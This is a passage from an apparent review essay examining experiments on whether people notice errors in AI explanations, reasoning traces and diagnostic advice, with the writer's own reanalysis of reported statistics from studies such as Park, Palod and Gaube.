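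People may see an explanation without reading it closely. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice from a table of facts about the student, then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation of which facts had counted most, and made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. The experiment varied the explanation's format and whether the AI was right, but not the explanation's quality.

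The researchers had expected participants to read the explanations in detail. To find people who were not taking the task seriously, they hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw it, 87% did not follow it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

But most of these people do not seem to have been careless. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, presumably because people decided easy cases faster. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone's first choice was right and the AI agreed with it, so participants had little reason to read a justification of something they already believed. Across all cases, they spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did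 not.

This is efficient as long as people and the AI make different mistakes. When they make the same mistake, people will give the least attention to an explanation that could reveal it.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own 73%. People who saw written explanations took about four times as long over their final choice as people who saw none, and they were much more likely to switch. Those with no experience of AI who saw written explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, so the extra reading time did little to help them tell good advice from bad.

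These comparisons between formats need some caution because Spillner and colleagues tested the formats in two rounds, each with a different AI. The first round covered highlighting and a condition with no explanation, and the second covered written explanations and bar charts. They also analysed the data in this way only after their original plan had failed.

### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision), because people can doubt an answer without checking it. It also separates attempted from successful verification, because people can check an answer and still miss the mistake. Warren and colleagues' count of opened documents measures attempts, while Irons and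 colleagues' error rates measure success.

Their paper reviews other researchers' work and reports no experiment of its own. They are interested in AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. Users of these systems want to get something done, like changing a booking, and are not looking for mistakes. They may also assume the organisation has vetted the answers.

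Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of such advisers, so most of their evidence comes from similar tasks. All 18 studies in their table deal with reliance, but only six deal with verification and two with skepticism, and none deals with all three. So when a warning or a source changes what people accept, it is often unclear whether they became more doubtful, checked more often or got better at finding mistakes. The distinction matters because people may doubt an answer and still accept it. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot that sometimes gave false information, some of those who relied on it too much hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway.

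According to Blanchard and colleagues, general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail seems more promising, perhaps because it helps them decide which answers to check. An accurate source does not help if nobody looks for it. An Air Canada customer received misleading information from the airline's chatbot even though the correct information was on the same website. A tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible.

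### Records of ordinary use

People in all these experiments knew researchers were studying their decisions, and many had little to do except assess answers. Records from search engines and chatbots show what people do when they ask questions for their own reasons.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of these produced an AI summary above the usual results. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to a page with a summary.

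People clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google showed them more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a question may want only a short answer, while someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website.

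The 1% figure may also be slightly too low. Pew recorded which pages people visited but not what was on their screens, so it repeated the searches in April and assumed the summaries had not changed. It looked at no more than three cited links per summary. But when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted a click on it as a click in the summary, which could make the figure too high.

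These problems probably don't hide many clicks on sources, but users can also check a summary in other ways. They might compare it with the snippets below it, search again in different words or ask a friend. Pew Research Center records a second search as continuing to use Google, whether the user doubted the summary or had moved on to another subject.

Chatbot conversations contain more direct evidence, because users sometimes type their doubts. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, published in early 2026, examines anonymised conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, for signs of skilled use, such as questioning Claude's reasoning and checking facts. The Decoder's article *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* reports that the analysis covered nearly 10,000 conversations from January, and that Claude produced a document, code or an interactive tool in 12.3% of them.

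In those conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. The Decoder takes this to mean that people check less when the output looks polished. But the gap may also reflect that people who ask for a program want something different from people who ask for an explanation. People who ask for a program can also test it by running it, which the conversation doesn't show unless they report the result.

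The same is true of anyone who reads Claude's answer and looks it up elsewhere. According to gu-log's *Do You Actually Know How to Use AI?* (2026), a blog post about the index, only 11 of the 24 behaviours chosen for study could be observed. The post also notes that the conversations came from a single week and mostly from early adopters, and that each behaviour was recorded only as present or absent. A user who asked "are you sure?" once might therefore count the same as one who challenged every step.

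Pew's and Anthropic's figures can show that visible checking is rare or that it varies with the task. They don't show whether the answers were right or whether people went on to use them, so they can't show how often people accepted a wrong answer because they hadn't checked. Someone who didn't click may have believed a false summary about a medicine, or may have read a correct one about when a film came out.

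## Reasoning traces with errors planted in them

Readers can check an answer without opening its sources by reading the reasoning that comes with it. DeepSeek's R1 model shows its whole reasoning trace, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary. A trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but readers can still check the steps for mistakes.

Researchers need to know where mistakes are to find out whether readers notice them. The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment arose by chance, each in a different question. Park and colleagues instead planted errors in sound reasoning and asked readers whether they saw an error.

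### Missing steps, contradictions and invented details

The 800 participants were online workers in the United States. Each saw a picture and a short description of one moral scenario, then read an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in a benchmark called MORALISE, and half contradicted it. The experiment also varied the quality of the reasoning.

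Park and colleagues began with reasoning that a language model and two human annotators had checked for errors. Some participants saw this sound version. For the others, the researchers made one small change:

- **Omission.** They deleted a step that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- **Contradiction.** They rewrote a step to deny its original claim, so that it clashed with an earlier one.
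- **Invention.** They added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
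| **Omission** | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| **Contradiction** | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| **Invention** | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people reported an error. Planted contradictions and inventions raised that share by more than 50 percentage points, and omissions raised it by about 24.

Park and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that people often equate trust with agreement, whatever the flaws in the reasoning. Contradictions and made-up content lowered both agreement and trust, with trust falling by about a point from an average of only 3.23. The researchers decided who saw which kind of reasoning, so the errors very likely caused the drop. Acceptance seems to depend partly on the quality of an explanation, at least when people can see the errors.

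Omissions had much smaller effects. They are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to think of something that is not on the page. In 27.5% of cases with an omission, participants missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The paper's appendix splits these cases by verdict and gives rates of 42% and 35% for omissions, which is inconsistent with 27.5% overall, but omissions have the highest rate in both analyses.

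Some of the omissions may not have been real faults. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered some of the deleted steps too obvious to mention. People leave out such steps when they argue with each other, and a reader who easily fills one in has little reason to report an error.

AI models had the same difficulty. The researchers asked six image-capable models the same question they had asked people, and the models found 70–94% of the contradictions but only 30–68% of the omissions. In a separate test, the wording of the question made a large difference. One model found 31% of omissions when asked whether there was any error, and 79% when the question defined the three types of error. With both wordings, it reported errors in 20% of the sound explanations. When asked specifically to look for missing premises, it found 90% of omissions but also objected to half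 of the sound explanations. Nobody has tried the more specific questions on human readers, who might also find more omissions, perhaps with a similar increase in false alarms.

### Agreement followed the verdict more than the reasoning

The averages above combine verdicts that matched the benchmark with verdicts that contradicted it. The paper's appendix reports them separately ("right" here means only that the verdict matched the benchmark's label):

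| | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| **Omission** | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| **Contradiction** | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| **Invention** | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

The verdict affected agreement much more than the reasoning did. When the reasoning was sound, agreement was 3.3 points higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Planting a contradiction in the reasoning for a right verdict lowered agreement by 1.2 points.

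People also reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, even in sound reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. This can be reasonable, because someone who is confident that an action is wrong can infer that an argument for its being acceptable has an error somewhere, even if they can't say where.

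The researchers also argue that people who agree with a verdict are less likely to examine the reasoning behind it. The results give little support for this when split by whether the verdict was right. A contradiction raised the share of people who reported an error by 51 percentage points when the verdict was right and by 55 when it was wrong. Inventions raised it by 47 and 51 points, and omissions by 27 and 21. People were about equally sensitive to the planted errors in both cases, but more willing to call any reasoning faulty when the verdict was wrong.

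Dislike of the verdict also partly explains the earlier finding that people who noticed an error trusted the system much less than people who missed it. Participants who disliked the verdict were both more likely to report an error and less likely to trust the system.

Planted errors mainly made people agree less with correct verdicts. Agreement with wrong verdicts was already low, and omissions and contradictions hardly changed it. The gap in agreement between correct and wrong verdicts therefore shrank from 3.3 points with sound reasoning to between 2.2 and 2.6 points with flawed reasoning. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar result with logic puzzles.

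In this experiment, people gained nothing from marking down a verdict for bad reasoning, because the researchers had planted errors equally often behind right and wrong verdicts. In ordinary use, marking down answers this way would help if flawed reasoning usually led to wrong answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) suggests that this link can be weak. Its researchers trained models on grade-school maths problems, using only valid traces, and then checked the traces the models generated. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace, so a reader who rejected every answer with a faulty step would have rejected those too.

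The order of the questions may also have affected the results, because participants always answered the question about errors before rating their agreement and trust. Someone who has just searched the reasoning for mistakes may be more critical of the verdict than someone who just reads an answer, so these results may overstate how much flawed reasoning lowers agreement in everyday use.

### Confident wording

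Park and colleagues also varied how sure the reasoning sounded. They added words such as "might" and "perhaps" to make it hesitant, or "definitely" and "without doubt" to make it confident, and assigned the versions at random. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hesitant wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Average agreement and trust hardly differed.

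Park and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages appear to include the sound explanations, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning, while the three flawed kinds alone average 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. The researchers report that the effect was largest for omissions, which suggests that people did miss more real errors, but they do not report a separate test of this.

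In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people believed confident answers more than hesitant ones. Those participants judged many answers with different levels of stated confidence, while Park and colleagues' participants saw only one answer and had nothing to compare it with. The topics also differed. Most people have their own view about whether an action is wrong and may not care how sure an AI sounds, but they need some help judging an unfamiliar trivia answer.

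### Exam problems that readers could not solve

With moral scenarios, people can compare the verdict with their own opinion. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted a task in which people had to depend on the explanation. They gave high-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems themselves.

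Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned an extra 25 cents for each accurate judgement. The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five groups:

- **No explanation.** Participants saw only the problem and the answer.
- **Trace.** They also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- **Summary.** They saw a summary of the trace, of up to 250 words, by another model.
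- **Case for the answer.** They saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, also by another model.
- **Cases for and against.** They saw reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

The experiment varied the type of explanation and whether the answer was right. The wrong answers were R1's own mistakes. Unlike Park and colleagues, the researchers did not plant errors or compare good and bad explanations of the same kind.

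Palod and colleagues summarise the results with a measure they call false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, their false trust rate is 40%. This differs from the acceptance rate for wrong answers, which is a measure of overreliance. If someone sees four right and four wrong answers and accepts two of the wrong ones, their acceptance rate for wrong answers is 50% however many right ones they accept. Their false trust rate is 33% if they accept all four right answers and 67% if they accept only one.

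The false trust rate also depends on how often the AI is right. Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, and the false trust rates ranged from 41% to 47%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would have been between 7% and 9% in every group.

The acceptance rates are easier to compare with other experiments. They can be worked out from two other figures in the paper. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that were right. Because there were equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the acceptance rate for wrong answers is:

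recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

In the trace group, recall was 76.0% and precision was 57.9%, so people accepted 76.0 × 42.1 ÷ 57.9, or about 55%, of the wrong answers. The same calculation for all five groups gives:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47.3% |
| **Trace** | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 41.9% |
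| **Summary** | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 43.6% |
| **Case for the answer** | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 43.9% |
| **Cases for and against** | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 40.9% |

The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by no more than about 1.5 points.

### Were the traces "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rates do not fit this conclusion well. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. A trace that was only persuasive should have raised both by similar amounts. Discrimination was 21 points with the trace, the same as with the two-sided explanation.

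The case for the answer comes closer to fitting the description, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points. But it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, so people still told right answers from wrong ones better than they did without an explanation.

Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But in their results, false trust was highest in the group without an explanation. They note this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

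The groups were too small to show whether traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of the wrong ones came from the same two problems. Discrimination was about 13 points higher in the trace group than in the group without an explanation, but the margin of error on that difference is roughly 19 points either way, so the traces could have helped considerably or not at all. The margin is wider still if some people are better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones, because each person made eight of the judgements.

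The paper's significance tests compare every other group with the two-sided group, so they don't show whether the trace and no-explanation groups differed significantly. The trace and two-sided groups had almost the same accuracy (60.5% and 60.4%, *p* = 0.93). People accepted somewhat more wrong answers with the trace than with the two-sided explanation, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14).

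Five of the paper's 15 comparisons were significant. Three of these concern how helpful people found the explanations, and the other two favour the two-sided explanation. People judged answers more accurately with it than without any explanation (*p* = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers with it than with the one-sided case (*p* = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 comparisons.

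These two results also look weaker in the paper's simpler analysis. The difference in accuracy between the two-sided explanation and no explanation was 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0. That interval includes zero, as does the interval for the wrong-answer comparison with the one-sided explanation. The significant results come from a regression that accounts for differences between people and between problems. This would normally make its estimates less certain than the simple comparison, but here they appear more certain.

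### Why a trace might help

If traces did help, it's unclear how, since most participants couldn't solve the problems. Participants may have noticed signs of difficulty in the traces. In one of the paper's examples, R1's trace applies a rule about integrals, then continues with "But wait" and derives the rule again. If such passages are more common when the model's answer is wrong, a reader could use them as a warning without understanding the maths. A summary would remove most of them, which would explain why discrimination was lower with the summary than with the trace, although that difference may be due to chance. Palod and colleagues did not test this idea.

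The benefit of a trace may also depend on what readers already know. Before each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 47% of answers correctly without an explanation and 59% with a trace. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80% correctly without an explanation and 64% with a trace.

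A long trace may therefore give some guidance to people who have no other way to judge an answer, and distract people who do. But participants chose these categories themselves, and those who claimed to know an answer in one group may have been more knowledgeable than those who did in another. With 25 people per group, splitting the judgements three ways leaves very few judgements in some categories.

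People's ratings did not match how much the explanations seemed to help. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided cases, 72.4% of the two-sided explanations, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided cases after R1 had already answered, so they could not have described how R1 reached its answers. The question seems to have measured how plausible the explanations were rather than how faithful they were to R1's reasoning.

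Participants also accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they called helpful and 35.6% of the others. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who find a trace helpful come to believe that the model reasoned correctly. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also suggests that R1's traces are hard to read. Each of four groups of 25 people read one kind of text: R1's traces, summaries of them, post-hoc explanations of them, or traces that an algorithm generated to be correct. People found the algorithm's traces the easiest to follow. The study collected ratings and did not test whether easier traces helped people find mistakes.

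### Arguments for and against an answer

Compared with no explanation, the two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than any other type did, and it raised acceptance of right ones. The summary had the same effects, but smaller ones. Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided explanation to peer review, in which reviewers describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them.

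A reviewer, though, is supposed to identify real weaknesses, whereas the model had to give reasons against every answer, including the right ones. In the paper's example, R1 solves an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer are that someone might misapply a rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong. R1 did none of these things, but a reader who can't check the calculation would not be able to tell these possible mistakes from real ones.

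That may be why people accepted fewer right answers with the two-sided explanation than with the trace (68% compared with 76%). They also accepted fewer wrong answers (47% compared with 55%). Both drops are almost the same size, and half of the answers in this study were wrong, so people judged answers about equally accurately with either format. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a more accurate AI, they would judge them more accurately with the trace. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation.

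The two-sided explanation may still be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. Bansal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they highlighted evidence for both possible labels of a review.

### Finding the wrong step

In the experiments so far, people judged a whole argument. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked people to point to the wrong step and compared six ways of laying out the reasoning, from a direct answer to a plan followed by its solution. All of the reasoning came from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model.

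The researchers recruited 50 students in classes at their university. Each worked on one kind of problem: grade-school maths, logic, or questions that combined several facts. In the error-finding task, each participant saw one problem with all six versions of the reasoning, in random order. Some versions contained one planted error, either a miscalculation or a false premise. Participants had to pick the faulty step or say there was no error. At the end of the study, they chose their favourite format.

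| | Overall favourite | False alarms | Errors located | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct answer** | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| **Step by step** | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| **Most common result of five attempts** | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| **Plan, then solution** | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| **Series of smaller questions** | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| **General template, then solution** | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

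Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but are better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, yet participants located only 57.1% of the errors in it. A plan may make reasoning look well organised while giving the reader more text to search.

However, the plan and the step-by-step format were only two votes apart in popularity, since 26% of 50 people is 13 votes and 22% is 11. Participants also answered eight questions about which format was best for particular purposes, such as following the steps or detecting errors. Across all eight, they chose the step-by-step format 91 times, the plan 87 times and the smaller questions 83 times. They also said they would rely on the step-by-step format the most. These results fit fairly well with how they performed.

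Participants most often named the series of smaller questions as the best format for locating errors. They located 90.5% of the errors with it, second only to the step-by-step format, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms.

The false alarm rates rest on very few judgements. Each participant judged each format once in this task, so there were about 50 judgements per format, split between versions with errors and versions without. The lowest rate, 7.7%, fits 2 false alarms in 26 judgements, and the highest, 20.8%, fits 5 in 24. A difference of three false alarms could easily be due to chance. The gap in locating errors is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

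Even that gap may not come from the format alone. The researchers had to plant a separate error in each version, and some errors may have been easier to find than others. For the fact-based questions, they planted errors in only two formats, the smaller questions and the template, so these two included a type of problem that the other four did not. Participants who had just read a correct version of the same solution could also find an error by comparing the two, which chatbot users normally can't do.

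The experiment also doesn't show whether any format protects people from wrong answers. Lim and colleagues started with 140 problems and kept 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so they planted errors only in reasoning that had originally led to a right answer. This kept the correctness of the original answer from influencing the comparison, but participants never saw the kind of reasoning a model produces when it goes wrong on its own. Such reasoning may contain several related mistakes, or a plausible misreading of the problem at the start that every later step follows correctly.

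The reasoning was also short, averaging fewer than four steps. Participants could check each calculation in a few seconds, much as people could follow the highlighted path through a maze. That probably helped them locate almost all the errors in the step-by-step format, whereas participants in Park and colleagues' study missed about a third of the contradictions in moral arguments.

The traces of current reasoning models can be far longer. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users said such traces were too long and repetitive, and that the steps were hard to connect. Some looked first at the plan, others at the main assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Even with short traces, Lim and colleagues found that participants often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Some of the interviewed users checked steps with a web search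 or their own knowledge, and one wanted a tool that would flag possible errors in the trace.

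## Physicians reading X-rays with AI advice

People who know a subject well should find it easier to reject a wrong AI answer, because they can compare it with their own judgement. Most participants in the experiments so far were online workers or students with no special training in the task. Several experiments on X-rays compare radiologists, who specialise in reading medical images, with physicians who read X-rays as a smaller part of their job.

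### The same advice from a doctor or an AI

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine in the United States and Canada. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice consisting of a diagnosis and the findings that supported it. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Human experts had written all of the advice.

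Six of the eight diagnoses were right and two were wrong, with the wrong ones assigned at random. The researchers wrote plausible findings to support each wrong diagnosis. The experiment therefore varied whether the diagnosis was right and where it supposedly came from, but it did not vary the quality of the explanation independently of the diagnosis.

The doctors rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with it, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult that source again. Radiologists rated wrong advice about 1.0 point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points lower. The standard errors suggest that this difference between the groups is not due to chance. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the other physicians had no significant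 preference.

Wrong advice still seemed to harm both groups' accuracy about equally. Radiologists were 40.10 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 37.53 points more accurate. Whether the advice was said to come from an AI or a colleague made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, so radiologists rated the AI lower but followed it about as often as a colleague. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that some radiologists expressed doubts because they thought they should.

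### How often each group accepted wrong advice

The similar losses make it look as though expertise gave no protection, but this depends on how the researchers scored the diagnoses. A doctor who agreed with right advice was correct, and so was a doctor who rejected wrong advice, even if they then suggested another wrong diagnosis. The gap in accuracy is therefore:

acceptance rate for right advice − (1 − acceptance rate for wrong advice)

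A doctor who accepts 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has an average acceptance rate of 70%. So does a doctor who accepts 75% of right advice and 65% of wrong advice, although the first doctor is much better at telling right advice from wrong. The average measures how readily doctors accept advice in general.

The acceptance rates give a clearer comparison. They follow from the accuracy gap and the share of doctors who accepted both, one or neither of the two wrong diagnoses:

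| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted both wrong diagnoses** | 28% | 42% |
| **Accepted neither** | 28% | 17% |
| **Wrong advice accepted** | about 50% | about 62% |
| **Right advice accepted** | about 90% | about 75% |
| **Discrimination** | about 41 points | about 13 points |

Radiologists were thus much better at telling right advice from wrong advice, but they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses.

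All the doctors in the experiment received advice, so the rates include diagnoses they would have made without it. The difference in discrimination may therefore come entirely from skill at reading X-rays rather than skill at judging advice.

Some of the wrong advice was also harder to catch because it involved known weaknesses in how doctors read X-rays. In two of the cases, the abnormality was in a place that doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung, and wrong advice lowered accuracy considerably. In another, overlapping ribs could be mistaken for a nodule. According to Gaube and colleagues, doctors could have found the right diagnosis in these cases by magnifying the image and adjusting its contrast. The viewer let them do both, but they first had to suspect that something was wrong.

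### Arrows beside correct diagnoses

The 2021 experiment gave everyone the same kind of explanation, so it could not show whether explanations helped. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same cases to test whether adding an arrow pointing to the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis helped. Each of 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians saw four cases with arrows and four without. The analysis covered six of the eight cases, because one X-ray showed nothing abnormal and a technical problem removed the arrows from another.

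Arrows raised the other physicians' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (*p* = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41 points (*p* = 0.120). Two effects of the same size can easily produce one *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 and one above it, so these results don't establish that arrows help only non-radiologists.

To find out whether the groups differ, researchers have to test the difference between their gains, which is 2.25 points. The reported *p*-values imply a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the arrows could have helped the other physicians much more than the radiologists, or somewhat less. Gaube and colleagues did not use their statistical model to test whether the effect of the arrows depended on expertise. They had planned to recruit 128 doctors in each group but did not reach that number.

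Radiologists also had less room to improve. They were right 94.61% of the time when the advice had arrows and supposedly came from an AI. Going from 90% to 93.4% accuracy eliminates about a third of a doctor's errors, a slightly larger share than going from 80% to 85.7%. Arrows did seem to help radiologists on the most difficult case.

A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct. Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice, so a doctor who accepted everything without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. The arrows shown with some of the advice reduced underreliance, but may also have increased overreliance, as explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer reviews.

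The researchers tested only correct advice because they wanted an ideal scenario and worried that one or two mistakes in eight cases would make the advisor look incompetent. They expect that their participants would have accepted wrong advice too, because doctors accepted right advice without arrows at similar rates in both experiments. This evidence is indirect, since people who accept similar amounts of right advice can differ in how much wrong advice they accept. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also tested only correct advice, and lists this as a limitation.

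Radiologists in the second experiment did not rate AI advice lower than human advice. To find out why, Gaube and colleagues compared how participants in the two experiments rated correct advice without arrows. Advice labelled as human averaged almost the same in both (5.28 and 5.26), but AI advice averaged 4.96 in the first and 5.28 in the second. They suggest that doctors in the first experiment had seen the AI make mistakes and forgave its mistakes less readily than a human's. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes earlier research with a similar result, in which doctors and patients tolerated errors by AI less than errors by physicians. But the experiments took place two years apart with different participants, so the samples may have differed in other ways.

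### Marked areas and typical examples

A later experiment with 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, used the same eight cases to compare two kinds of explanation. Some doctors saw a box around the area of the X-ray that supposedly informed the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the condition next to the patient's. As in the first experiment, the AI's diagnosis was right in six cases and wrong in two. The experiment had no group without explanations.

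| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct diagnosis when the advice was right** | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| **Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong** | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| **Time spent on right advice** | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| **Time spent on wrong advice** | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, although there were too few of these cases to rule out a moderate difference. Doctors did badly with both formats, partly because the scoring was stricter than in the 2021 experiment and required them to give the correct diagnosis, not just reject the wrong one.

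The researchers also combined agreement and speed into one score, which they interpret as "reliance without verification". Doctors who saw boxes scored higher whether the advice was right or wrong. But the score can rise just because doctors decide faster. When the advice was wrong, doctors who saw boxes were about four seconds faster and nearly as accurate, so most of the difference probably came from speed. A box could save time by showing a doctor where to look, so these doctors may have checked the advice faster rather than skipped checking it.

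Radiologists in this experiment also saw a larger difference in usefulness between right and wrong advice than the other physicians did. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the others.

### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Fok and Weld suggested that an explanation can help a doctor if it reveals that the AI made a diagnosis for an absurd reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

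Each participant assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some AI predictions came from a standard model and others from systematically biased models. The explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

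The experiment therefore varied the quality of the AI's predictions and whether they came with an explanation. The explanations of biased predictions showed a bad reason, but no explanation of a sound prediction did.

Healthcare Dive reports that the standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline, or 4.4 points with explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not a significant improvement. A clinician who recognised the bias and ignored the model could have recovered all 11.3.

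This result is disappointing for explanations that reveal how a model works, because these explanations did reveal the problem. To use them, a clinician had to know that the highlighted feature was irrelevant to the diagnosis and that the highlighting showed what had influenced the model. A clinician who took the highlighting as a rough guide to where the AI had looked might have seen no reason to worry. Jabbour calls for explanations that clinicians can understand, but the experiment did not test which of these two things clinicians had failed to understand. It also had no group of radiologists, who might have noticed more quickly that bone density is of little use in diagnosing pneumonia.

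### Explanations for specialists

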